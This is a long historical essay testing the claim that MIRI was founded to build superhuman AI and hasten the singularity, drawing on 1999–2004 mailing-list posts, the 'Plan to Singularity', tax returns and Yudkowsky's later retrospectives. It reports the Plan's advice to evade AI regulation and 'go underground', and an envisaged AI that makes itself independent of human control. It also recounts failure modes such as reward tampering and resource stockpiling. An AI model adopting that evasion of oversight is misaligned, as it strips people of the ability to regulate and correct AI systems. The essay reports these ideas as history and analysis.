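# Did MIRI begin as an institute to build AI and hasten the singularity?

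## What the claim says, and the parts that can be checked separately

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that wants the world to stop developing artificial intelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, usually shortened to the Singularity Institute, and took its present name in January 2013. People often say that it began with nearly the opposite purpose, which was to build a superhuman AI and bring on the "singularity" sooner. MIRI says much the same on its history page, which gives the founders' goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI" and describes stopping AI development as "the only reasonable response" to the risk of human extinction.

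Critics who use the story against MIRI and the wider AI safety movement are therefore repeating something already public. How much of it is true remains an open question. The short version combines several claims, and MIRI's one sentence supports some of them much better than others.

### The founders and their vocabulary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the institute. Yudkowsky was a twenty-year-old, self-taught writer on AI, and the other two were internet entrepreneurs who provided the first funding. They incorporated in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000, with Brian Atkins as director and Yudkowsky as research fellow. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology, gives the date as 27 July, while Wikipedia's article on the institute, which a blog copied under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives 22 July.

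Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropians mailing list, an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) described Extropianism as a libertarian strain of transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology. Its members advocated artificial superintelligence as a way to abolish disease and even death, so wanting to see such a machine built was not unusual among the people Yudkowsky talked to. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list how the Extropy Institute and similar bodies had started, where their early funders came from and how they had incorporated. He warned readers not to take the question as a promise, but he had an institute within eleven months.

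The meaning of the claim depends on what "singularity" means. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word as a name for a future period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life. The institute's founders used it more narrowly, for the technological creation of an intelligence greater than human, an event that a group of programmers could in principle cause. In their sense, hastening the singularity means getting the first superhuman mind made earlier. Faster computers or better medicine would count only so far as they helped with that.

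The founders planned to build a "seed AI". In a 2001 announcement on the website of the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organisation focused mainly on nanotechnology, the Singularity Institute defined this as AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would write a system less able than a person but able to examine and change its own design. Each improvement would make the system slightly better at designing AI, so it would find changes that the previous version had missed. If the process did not stall, the system would eventually surpass human ability. A tiny charity could imagine building a superhuman mind this way because its programmers would have to write only the initial system.

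"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose designers have built its goals so that it acts benevolently toward humans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated friendliness as a matter of design features and cognitive architecture that engineers would have to build in. The problem is now usually called "alignment", but that word came into use more than a decade after the institute's founding, so its absence from the early papers would reflect only a difference in vocabulary.

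"Singularitarian" at first meant anyone who believed in the idea of a singularity, but Yudkowsky and his associates used the word for someone who works to bring it about. *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), the founding notice of a mailing list Yudkowsky controlled, describes Singularitarians as people who want the singularity "as fast as possible".

### Four assertions in one

The claim divides into four parts:

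- (a) The founders meant to build a superhuman AI.
- (b) They meant to bring the singularity sooner than it would otherwise have come.
- (c) They gave no thought to its dangers.
- (d) The organisation reversed itself by about 2002 or 2003.

Wanting to build a superhuman AI is different from wanting to hasten the singularity, even though building one would produce a singularity on the founders' definition. Someone might want to build the first superhuman AI because he expects others to build one anyway and trusts himself to do it more safely. He need not be in a hurry, except to stay ahead of them. Someone else might care only about speed and fund other people's laboratories to go faster, without building anything himself.

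MIRI's phrase "accelerating progress" is about speed and, read strictly, leaves open whether the institute was to build AI or only help it along. The evidence for building comes from other sources, some of it very direct. A few weeks after the incorporation, Natasha Vita-More, a member of the Extropians list, asked whether the institute meant to do research on the coming singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000), signing as the institute's director, quoted that answer in full in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* and raised no objection. He added only that another futurist, John Smart, was working on conferences and singularity studies.

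The assertion that the founders gave no thought to danger is the most sweeping of the four, and a single counterexample would disprove it. It also blurs the distinction between someone who never considered that a superhuman AI could do harm and someone who considered it but decided the problem would take care of itself, perhaps because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to be good. The second person was arguably more reckless, but he did think about the danger. MIRI writes that Yudkowsky "realized that there would in fact be a problem" of aligning such an AI with human values, which could describe either person.

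It would be surprising if the founders had been completely unaware of the danger, given the people they associated with. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, first described the loop of self-improvement in 1965, and he did so with a warning. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Bostrom joined the Extropy discussion group in 1996, and according to Khatchadourian his first paper on superintelligence, from the 1990s, treated it as potentially perilous. His audience then was mainly other transhumanists. None of this proves that the founders of the Singularity Institute took the danger seriously, but they did not have to discover it themselves.

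A claim that the organisation "reversed itself" by 2003 could refer to three changes. The organisation could have shifted its priority from speed to safety while still intending to build a superhuman AI. It could also have given up that intention, or gone further and opposed everyone else's attempts. The claim could be true of the first change and false of the other two.

MIRI lists both Yudkowsky's realisation and the organisation's decision to devote most of its research to alignment under the heading 2000–2003. His change of mind and the institute's change of direction are hard to tell apart because the institute was so small. When it hired Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004, he became its second full-time employee, according to Wikipedia's 2005 article.

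### How "accelerate" got into the story

Accounts differ on why MIRI was founded and when it changed direction. Wikipedia's article is the most useful one to trace, partly because so many people rely on it and old copies survive.

The word "accelerate" was a late addition to the article. In November 2005 the article described an institute with the goal of developing a theory of Friendly AI and "implementing that theory as a software system". It said the founders had set up the institute after long discussion of the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence. A copy from April 2011, *Singularity Institute* (2011), also says the founders set out to develop safe AI software. Neither version mentions hurrying.

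These early versions are not necessarily more accurate. The 2005 text reads as though a supporter wrote it (it describes a conference appearance as "yet another strong showing"). By then the institute had been publishing on Friendly AI for four years, so a sympathetic editor could easily have assumed that it was already concerned with the subject in the summer of 2000.

A later copy of the article, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, whose references date from August 2018, describes the founding differently. According to this version, Yudkowsky established the institute "originally to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence, but focused since 2005" on the risks. The editors cited three sources for the original purpose, none of them from 2000.

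One source is an article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. *MIRI* (2015) quotes Luke Muehlhauser as saying, "Amusingly, the Institute was founded to accelerate toward artificial intelligence." Muehlhauser ran the organisation from late 2011 and was well placed to hear how it began. But he first visited it that year, eleven years after the founding, so his account is second-hand. He also made the remark in passing, for its irony.

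Another is Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, which does not support the sentence. Khatchadourian wrote that in 2005 the Singularity Institute "began to operate out of Silicon Valley" and that its primary founder published a stream of writing on the dangers of AI. He did not state a founding purpose or describe a change of aim. The remaining citation is an October 2014 *Financial Times* article by Richard Waters, also a journalist's account written long after the event.

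"Since 2005" probably came from Khatchadourian's sentence. The institute did move from the Atlanta area to California in February 2005. Wikipedia's editors cited Khatchadourian for the claim that it moved to Silicon Valley and "began to focus" on the risks, but the second part is not in his text. They seem to have mistaken the move for a change of mission. The first concern with safety cannot date from 2005, because Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001.

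By late 2026 the article had changed again. Its opening paragraph no longer has the line about acceleration, and describes MIRI's initial work as a friendly AI approach to system design, together with predicting the rate of technological development. The history section still says the purpose was to accelerate the development of AI, with the same three citations, and still links the focus on risk to the arrival in Silicon Valley in 2005. The two sections therefore give readers different ideas of how the organisation started.

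The New Statesman (2025) gave the institute's goal as "to create a transhuman artificial intelligence", which includes building AI but not hastening the singularity. MIRI's own sentence mentions only the hastening. The full popular claim combines the two, and neither source makes it alone.

The disagreement over dates also affects how long the period of uncomplicated enthusiasm lasted. If MIRI's range of 2000–2003 is right, it lasted at most three and a half years, while the organisation was little more than Yudkowsky, his funders and some volunteers. If Wikipedia's 2005 were right, it would have lasted nearly five years and continued after the organisation hired an executive director.

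### Which evidence should count for most

Documents from the time deserve the most weight because they show what the founders told one another, their donors and the authorities before anyone knew how things would turn out. Many survive, including posts to mailing lists, Yudkowsky's published plans, the institute's announcements, and the annual tax returns, on which a US charity must state its purpose. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page has returns going back to 2000.

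These sources still need some care. Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) before the institute existed, and once it did, he added a note that much of the document had become obsolete, including perhaps the whole idea of starting an AI industry. The Singularitarian mailing list was on the institute's website, with a notice that readers should regard it as under Yudkowsky's personal control. Such texts are excellent evidence of what Yudkowsky wanted, but the institute's own statements are better evidence of what it undertook to do. Even the tax return for 2000 is slightly late as evidence of the founding, because annual returns are completed after the year ends, and by the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky was already circulating drafts on Friendly AI.

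The founders' recollections come next. Only the founders know the motives that nobody wrote down. In the Future of Life Institute article, Yudkowsky recalled realising "with some dismay" that making an AI share human values would be technically very hard, which a tax return would not record. But people who have changed their minds tend to exaggerate the difference between their old and new views, and they are often vague about when the change happened.

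MIRI's history page is slightly weaker evidence than these recollections. It is unsigned, and its latest entry covers 2025, a quarter of a century after the events. But Yudkowsky still works at MIRI and could have had the sentence corrected, and an organisation that now campaigns against AI development has no obvious reason to invent an accelerationist past.

Muehlhauser's remark, the magazine pieces, and Wikipedia rank last because they come from people who were not there. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they draw on each other. Wikipedia gives three citations for "accelerate", but Khatchadourian never addressed the point and Muehlhauser was repeating what he had heard.

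## Checking the founding documents, 1999 to 2001

The charter of the Singularitarian mailing list, which Yudkowsky published in April 1999, is the oldest of these documents and the bluntest about speed. Besides the line about bringing on the singularity "as fast as possible", *LIST* forbids members to discuss philosophy, ethics or morality, or whether a future is "desirable in principle".

Excluding these questions is weak evidence for part (c), the assertion that the founders gave no thought to danger. Yudkowsky called the questions "entirely legitimate" and sent them back to the Extropians list, where ethics was a favourite subject. He was responding to complaints that the Extropians never got round to discussing what to do now, and he hoped to attract rich people who would not sit through long debates. He also let members briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. By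 1999, then, he was treating the desirability of a singularity as settled among the people he recruited, and he may well have considered the question before that.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky proposed the institute in *The Plan to Singularity*, released on 1 January 2000. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which announced the plan to the Extropians, gave a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

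He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to write, so most of the Plan is about getting other people to do the work. Volunteers would first build an open-source core called Aicore, much as programmers around the world had built Linux. Early versions would supply general abilities, such as planning and prediction, but would not be intelligent. Programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis.

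The next step was an AI industry. Yudkowsky expected companies to want cheaper software rather than artificial experts, which had already disappointed investors. By his figure, information technology accounted for half of US capital spending, so a tool that cut the cost of writing and debugging programs would pay for itself quickly. Companies would then improve Aicore for their own reasons and share some of the improvements. An AI that was good at working on source code would also be a step towards one that could work on its own source code.

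Finally, a dedicated team would write the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. The institute would pay for the first prototype and for this last project. Yudkowsky imagined it starting with one or two full-time developers.

He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that could build things, including weapons, molecule by molecule. He considered it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wrote that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology". A superhuman AI was supposed to be powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe. The 2010 date was therefore his estimate of the deadline for getting one before such weapons arrived, not a forecast, and he would have preferred 2005.

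The forum post *Is Rushing Friendly AI Our Best Hope of Preventing Grey Goo?* quotes an early message in which Yudkowsky gave 2020 as his most realistic estimate for a seed AI and said he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. On those estimates, the war would come first unless someone sped up the AI, so a person who accepted them and cared only about human survival would want to hurry. Yudkowsky said that, from an altruistic point of view, he did not mind whether the singularity came now or in ten thousand years, provided that humanity survived to see it.

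This motive makes the founding story more sympathetic than the short version, but it does not refute part (b), because Yudkowsky still wanted the singularity to come sooner. It also counts less against part (c) than it might seem to, because the extinction he was thinking hard about would come from nanotechnology. He ended the message by explaining why he was "not being picky" about the kind of singularity he would accept. That is reasonable only if almost any superhuman AI is better than none. At the time he believed that a superintelligence would probably do right without anyone's help.

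The Plan is also hard to reconcile with what MIRI now campaigns for. Yudkowsky told supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI development, and to evade the regulations if they passed. He suggested keeping copies of all the work offshore and moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI research altogether, programmers could submit encrypted code anonymously, and he wrote that "we may need to go underground". He did not expect a complete ban in the United States unless the singularity became a major public issue. He thought the easiest path required that politicians not interfere and that most people not hear about the singularity or not believe it, but he doubted this could last.

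It is unclear how much of this the institute inherited, because Yudkowsky declared much of the Plan obsolete in a later note. Timelines dates that change to 1 September 2000. He now thought a small private team could write the seed AI, so the institute did not plan to develop it as open source. If the problem turned out harder than expected, the old strategy would be "a valid fallback plan". He had changed the method but not the goal, and in the note he did not withdraw his argument for haste or his advice about regulation.

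His own design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, had changed his mind. He had published a first version in 1998 and released a much revised one on 18 May 2000, ten weeks before the incorporation. Yudkowsky (2000) introduced the revised version in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He had previously thought of the seed AI project as the greatest project in human history, but by September he expected all of it to cost less than a typical large corporation had spent on fixing the Y2K bug. This confidence makes part (a) easier to believe of an organisation with three founders and hardly any money.

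### The institute's first autumn

In early September, Yudkowsky replied to Natasha Vita-More that the institute was there to build the superintelligence, and he ended with "And time is valuable." Atkins passed that remark on without objection too. Neither man mentioned friendliness in the exchange.

On 14 September, seven weeks after the incorporation, Yudkowsky told the Extropians he had been convinced that he needed to stop what he was doing and "write a Webpage specifically about Friendly AI". Timelines dates the earliest archived copy of the institute's website to the same day. The site therefore probably had no page specifically about Friendly AI when it went up, although Yudkowsky was already using the term and defending the idea in public.

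His opponent in that exchange was Samantha Atkins, a list member (not the co-founder Sabine Atkins). They were arguing about the "Sysop", Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that would act as a kind of operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Samantha Atkins doubted that such a mind could settle people's conflicts wisely without having been a person. She also thought that any intelligent system with goals might rebel against anyone in its way, whether or not it had evolved as humans did. Yudkowsky replied that an AI whose goal was to be friendly to humans would remove the interference and leave the humans alone. He added that it would of course invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human control. He admitted that he was "still thinking it through", but said that if he had to, he could write a complete set of instructions for the Sysop immediately, with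 some dangerous shortcuts.

This exchange shows that part (c) is wrong about the institute in September 2000. He called his own shortcuts dangerous, so he had given the danger some thought, though some people on the list plainly thought he had not given it enough.

Eugene Leitl, who was interested in molecular circuitry, was the most alarmed. In late September he said he would destroy individual AI facilities with nuclear weapons if they presented a convincing threat. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl would do this to people who understood AI well enough to build one. In his example, the builders told Leitl that they had worked hard on friendliness and thought the odds were as good as they would ever get. The question presupposes that the builders should judge when it is safe to proceed, which is much of what Leitl was disputing.

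By 2 October Leitl was making a milder request, asking Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky to re-evaluate the project and, in particular, to reconsider whether they would end up with what they were trying to build. He was most worried that they might use evolutionary algorithms, which produce programs by random variation and selection and so give the programmer less control over the result.

Atkins answered the last point by saying that the institute had no plans to use evolutionary methods. He mostly avoided the larger one, saying that other people were working on AI too and that the institute should be the least of Leitl's worries. He said that nobody was policing AI research and that he saw no sign anybody would, so the temporary halt Leitl wanted was not going to happen. Leitl suggested that perhaps there should be such a police force. Leitl's position in this exchange is much closer to MIRI's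 position today than that of the institute's director.

### The arithmetic of lives

Later that month Yudkowsky made the calculation that people now quote as evidence of how much he valued speed. It was about the Extropy Institute, not his own organisation. Yudkowsky had defended giving the institute money after a newcomer called it a scam. Another member, Zero Powers, then questioned the claim that a dollar given there did about a hundred times as much good as one given elsewhere.

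Yudkowsky's reply, which survives in Atkins's answer of 24 October, gives two ways to reach the same figure. He assumes that the Extropy Institute spends $1 million in total before the singularity and contributes 0.01% of the "win". With about six billion people alive, 0.01% of the lives at stake is 600,000. Dividing by $1 million gives 0.6 lives per dollar, or six lives for ten dollars.

The other calculation assumes that the Extropy Institute makes the singularity happen four days sooner. About 150,000 people died each day in 2000, so if the singularity ends death, those four days would save 600,000 lives, which again works out to six lives for every ten dollars. The factor of a hundred comes from Yudkowsky's guess that the Red Cross would struggle to save six more people with another thousand dollars.

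He invented the inputs, as he acknowledges with "say" and "if", and he gives no support in the message for the 0.01% or the four days. In both routes he also assumes that the singularity goes well. Still, in the second he clearly states that each day of delay means more deaths, which is evidence for part (b). This gives him a reason for haste besides outracing nanotechnology, since people would be dying every day even if nobody ever built a molecular weapon.

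Yudkowsky did not draw one consequence of combining the two routes. If 0.01% of a win is worth four days, and one reads the percentage as an increase in the chance of winning, then one percentage point is worth 400 days. It would be right to wait a year for anything that improved the odds by more than about 0.9 of a point. On his own numbers, making the outcome good matters far more than making it early. He could have answered that waiting lowered the odds by giving nanotechnology time to catch up. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for speed depend again on the nanotechnology forecast and much less on the daily deaths.

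Samantha Atkins challenged the assumption that both routes share. She hoped he was joking, and wrote that it was "not at all clear" that reaching the singularity would help billions of people rather than destroy them. She thought the work had to be much broader than racing towards it.

Brian Atkins answered for his colleague: "When Eliezer speaks of 'The Singularity' (tm?) he means a friendly one." He called friendly AI an "all important" issue and credited the Extropians' discussions with making some AI researchers more aware of it. This is very strong evidence of what the institute's director wanted in October 2000. It is weaker as a reply to Samantha Atkins, who had asked whether racing would bring about the good kind of singularity or the bad, because defining the singularity as friendly does not determine which kind arrives.

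On 6 November another list member, Spike Jones, said that advocates of nanotechnology always mentioned safeguards when they spoke in public. He asked what the institute's safeguards were and whether there was an off switch. Atkins replied that they thought about safety every day but did not plan an off switch. They intended to reduce every risk before anyone pressed the "on switch", and he believed this was feasible because the institute would have perfect control over the starting conditions and could run simulations from there. He conceded that it was all still conceptual, "or pre-conceptual". He also mentioned a competing project that he thought had some chance of "waking up" by 2003.

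Yudkowsky replied to Jones the same day that he used to be "somewhat cavalier about the issue of Friendly AI", mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective. He said he was now writing a section on the subject for *Coding a Transhuman AI* and giving it as much time as Jones could wish. He wrote this barely three months after the incorporation, so hindsight had little chance to distort his account. His reply suggests that critics could fairly replace part (c) with the claim that he had taken the danger from AI too lightly until shortly before then.

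### What the institute put on record

The institute's first tax return, for 2000, gives its "primary exempt purpose" as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Timelines found the same wording in use until 2006. This is very strong evidence for part (a), because the institute was telling the tax authorities that it existed to create such a machine. The word "Friendly" is equally direct evidence against part (c). The stated purpose contains nothing about speed.

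The institute probably filed that return in 2001, but the founders were already using the word "Friendly" in emails the previous autumn, so it is unlikely that the word was added later to make the founding look more careful than it was. The emails do not go back to July, so the document to check for the first seven weeks is the articles of incorporation. The 2005 Wikipedia article copied as *Yudkowsky* linked to them. Lawyers often word such articles very generally, so the absence of "Friendly" would show little.

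The institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001 and could start asking the public for tax-deductible donations. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon". He was more explicit in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the version for the Foresight Institute's readers, where he wrote that the long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first superhuman AI. He added that the institute was analysing Friendly AI and had begun to "evangelize" it to other AI projects.

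That announcement comes close to the popular claim, but it does not promise to bring the date forward. One can argue that an organisation trying to build the *first* such machine is necessarily trying to get there sooner than anyone else would. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine had been an idea for 35 years without anybody building one, and the founders did not intend to wait another 35. That is a good inference, but the explicit statements about haste are in the list charter, the Plan and the emails, where Yudkowsky was writing for himself or arguing with acquaintances.

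*Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June. Yudkowsky wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". He wanted friendliness to hold in any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including one far beyond human ability. He argued that designers therefore could not rely on the AI being too stupid to get round a restriction, or on its believing something false, because a self-improving AI would outgrow both. They should also assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

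He then argued that selfishness and the urge to rebel are products of evolution, and that an AI would not have them unless somebody put them in. Unfortunately, the same goes for empathy, so an AI would not be naturally hostile or friendly.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to make the AI friendly by having it understand what they were trying to achieve, rather than by giving it a list of rules. It could then do the right thing even where they had described it wrongly. He discussed the objection that an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the solar system into computer hardware and kill everyone. He observed that the example is frightening because everybody who hears it already knows that this would be unfriendly, and suggested that the problem might not arise if an AI could fully grasp what they know. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research,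 had raised a very similar case the previous autumn, using the Goldbach conjecture, and Yudkowsky had written at the time that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far".

Much of the rest is about how such a design could fail. The AI might make an honest mistake, pursue an intermediate goal so hard that it wrecked the goal it was supposed to serve, or tamper with its reward system. Yudkowsky proposed several layers of error-checking, and ethical prohibitions that would hold even when the AI's reasoning favoured breaking them. With the book-length paper, the institute issued guidelines for other AI developers, modelled on the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology.

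By the middle of 2001 the institute had published a long and serious treatment of the danger, but it had not become cautious about AI research in general. In the table of contents, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" (giving the technology up) and a plus sign beside "Selective Support".

### What the institute actually made

The institute's one substantial software project in these years was Flare, a programming language. Flare was to store programs and their data in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach notes to anything, because Yudkowsky thought that human thinking also works by attaching notes to things. In the Plan he had described the first version as the easiest and most conventional item on the timeline. It was not on the critical path to a seed AI, and he could hand it to somebody else.

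The institute launched Flare on 23 July 2001 under a volunteer-friendly open-source model, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. According to the Wikipedia article copied as *Yudkowsky*, it quietly shelved the work less than a year later because it had decided that inventing a new programming language for AI only reflected ignorance of the underlying theory. *Timelines* dates the official cancellation to 2003.

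The institute's other work was all on paper. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* came out in May 2001, a month before *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky reworked its theory into a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, and released a draft in April 2002. No seed AI followed. In November 2005 the institute had still not begun a full-scale attempt to write one, and it tentatively planned to use C++ or Java, two ordinary programming languages, when it did.

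## Dating the changes of aim: from speed to safety, and from building AI to opposing it

Contrary to part (d) of the claim, the organisation had not reversed itself by about 2002 or 2003. Yudkowsky did change his mind about the danger around then, but the institute went on hoping to build a superhuman AI for years afterwards, and it did not campaign against other people's AI projects until the 2020s.

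The fullest account of Yudkowsky's change of mind is his own, in a series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in September 2008. He was using his old mistakes to teach readers how to reason, so he had a motive to make them vivid. He was also working from memory. He said that he could hardly bear to read his old writing and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. The emails and papers from 2000 and 2001 are a useful check on his account.

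### The argument of 1997

The young Yudkowsky believed that intelligence brings morality. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking, so he expected a far better thinker to arrive at far better ethics. In 1997 he turned this into an argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructed that argument in 2008 in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

The argument uses expected utility, a standard way of choosing under uncertainty. For each action, one multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the action with the highest total. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, so that some things really are worth doing. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero. The value of an action is then:

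p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so it cannot affect the choice, even if p is only 1%. People should therefore act as though life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so the sensible course was to build a mind clever enough to find it.

To those who feared that such a mind would wipe out humanity, he replied that doing so might be right, in which case the machine would be correct. Otherwise, he argued, the objector must think that nothing was right or wrong, so building the machine could not be wrong.

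The mistake is in assigning a value of zero. Yudkowsky pointed out that any constant would have worked as well, because the term would still drop out if every outcome were worth 100. The argument depends only on all the outcomes being equally good, and he had no reason to think they were. He used "meaning" for a moral argument so compelling that any mind that understood it would obey it, and he assumed people meant the same thing by "right".

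Even if no such argument exists, people would rather live than die, so by their standards a future in which the machine kills everyone is worse than one in which it does not. The second term then differs from one action to another and no longer drops out. Yudkowsky's calculation left out this possibility. A superintelligence would be most dangerous in this case, because it would discover no moral truth that stopped it from killing people.

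He blamed some of this on haste. He had never defined "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously, and with so many lives at stake he thought he had to go ahead with the best concepts he had.

### From a small flaw to a full stop

Yudkowsky writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his doubts started with what looked like a minor flaw. In 2000 it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. By his own logic he could have dismissed this, since if nothing is right, then respecting people's wishes is not right either. But people who felt that way would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for something Atkins might regret.

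Yudkowsky decided to give the AI a fallback morality, in case a superintelligence did not find values of its own. To do that, he had to work out how to put values into a machine, which he had never tried in detail. He later said that his reasons for starting did not matter, because doing the work gradually changed his mind.

If Atkins was already paying, Yudkowsky had this thought around the time of the incorporation or later. That fits the emails. The assumption he admitted to Spike Jones in November 2000, that morality was objective, is the 1997 argument in brief, so he did not make up the outline of the story in 2008.

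In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky described his aim from 1996 to 2000 as "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", whether by evolutionary programming, open-source development or anything else that looked promising. This reasonably describes his thinking before the institute existed, but some details don't fit the institute's first autumn, when he had already dropped the open-source plan and Atkins had ruled out evolutionary methods. A critic who quotes the line as the institute's founding strategy is quoting slightly earlier plans.

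The same post is more reliable about 2001. Yudkowsky recalled that he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan and still wanted to start coding as soon as the institute had the money. He also recalled going back over his old arguments against banning technologies when he should have been rethinking his strategy. *Creating Friendly AI* supports his account, as it puts minus signs beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment".

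The decisive change came later and began with a science-fiction story. In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how evolution had produced human intelligence. After he put a draft online, a reader, Emil Gilliam, suggested that his design for an AI was too close to a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that engineers could not build a completely alien AI because they would not understand it. Then, for the story, he imagined a physical effect that made a particular outcome happen without any thinking.

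Human intelligence, natural selection and the imaginary effect all steered events into a small range of outcomes, and Yudkowsky called anything that did this an "optimization process". In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explained that the new term mattered because the word "goal" had encouraged him to imagine someone who wants something and might think better of it. An optimization process only needs a model of which actions lead to which results, and a utility function, which ranks the results. With a different utility function, the same process would steer toward different results just as competently. Greater intelligence would make it better at achieving those results, but wouldn't make them more desirable.

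He then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone for no purpose. Roughly, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, presumably because an AI that expects to learn later what is worth doing has a reason to stockpile the means of doing it.

Yudkowsky warned in that post that he was unsure of the order of these events, and even of the year. Five days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he gave the date as late 2002. One commenter thought most of it had happened about a year earlier, and remembered being relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared "in late 2000 or early 2001". But the institute released the first draft in April 2001, so the commenter's dates are also a little off. Late 2002 is more likely, because Yudkowsky remembered the insight as following Gilliam's question,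 and in April 2002 he had announced the draft that prompted the question. The commenter may have been thinking of when Yudkowsky first took up Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky concluded that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." He had been arguing that the risk of going ahead without full knowledge was worth taking, but he now thought that taking it would have killed him and everyone else. He reasoned that even the best available project offered no protection if it was not good enough. He no longer accepted the answer Atkins had given Eugene Leitl two years earlier, that other people were working on AI too.

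### Still planning to build

Yudkowsky no longer thought he was ready to write the AI, but he had not given up on writing it. He said in a message of 9 December 2002, quoted by another commenter on the 2008 post, that he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence if someone provided at least $100 million a year. But nobody was paying enough attention to support that, he wrote, so the institute worked on AI, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking." It is unclear whether he wrote this before or after his change of mind, but he evidently still felt short of time. In April 2003, according to Timelines, he told supporters that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality.

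The institute described itself more bluntly on its website, as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", a line quoted in April 2004 in Nicolas Nova's blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*. The institute may have written that line some years earlier and never revised it, but it was still presenting itself to the public this way more than a year after Yudkowsky's full stop.

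A month later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his theory of what a Friendly AI should try to do. He proposed that it work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed. He had moved a long way from expecting a superintelligence to discover the right values unaided, but he was still specifying a machine he wanted somebody to build.

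The tax returns trace the organisation's retreat better than any single document. Timelines collected the wording of the "primary exempt purpose" over the years:

| Tax years | Opening of the stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
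| From 2013 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

In 2007 the institute still wanted to develop an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and it added the aim of supporting a community of researchers. In 2010 it changed its stated aim from developing an AGI to developing "the theory and particulars" of one, and began to mention helping humanity survive new technologies in general. From 2013 it no longer said in the opening words of its stated aim who would create the intelligence.

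Publicity from 2007 made the institute sound more detached from building AI. An announcement for its conference, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), described it as an institute "for the study of safe advanced AI", and KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) called it a research and educational institute. A reader who saw only these descriptions could easily conclude that it had already given up building AI.

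In 2008 the institute helped fund OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had become the institute's director of research in 2007, started the project with the institute's grant and a large body of code that his company, Novamente, had written since 2001. Google's Summer of Code programme paid for eleven interns to work on it that summer.

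This was the institute's most direct support for building a general AI after Flare, and it came more than five years after its supposed reversal. It also fit poorly with what Yudkowsky was writing that same year about not being ready to code. The institute gave OpenCog less priority after the executive director, Tyler Emerson, left in early 2009, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That October he published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

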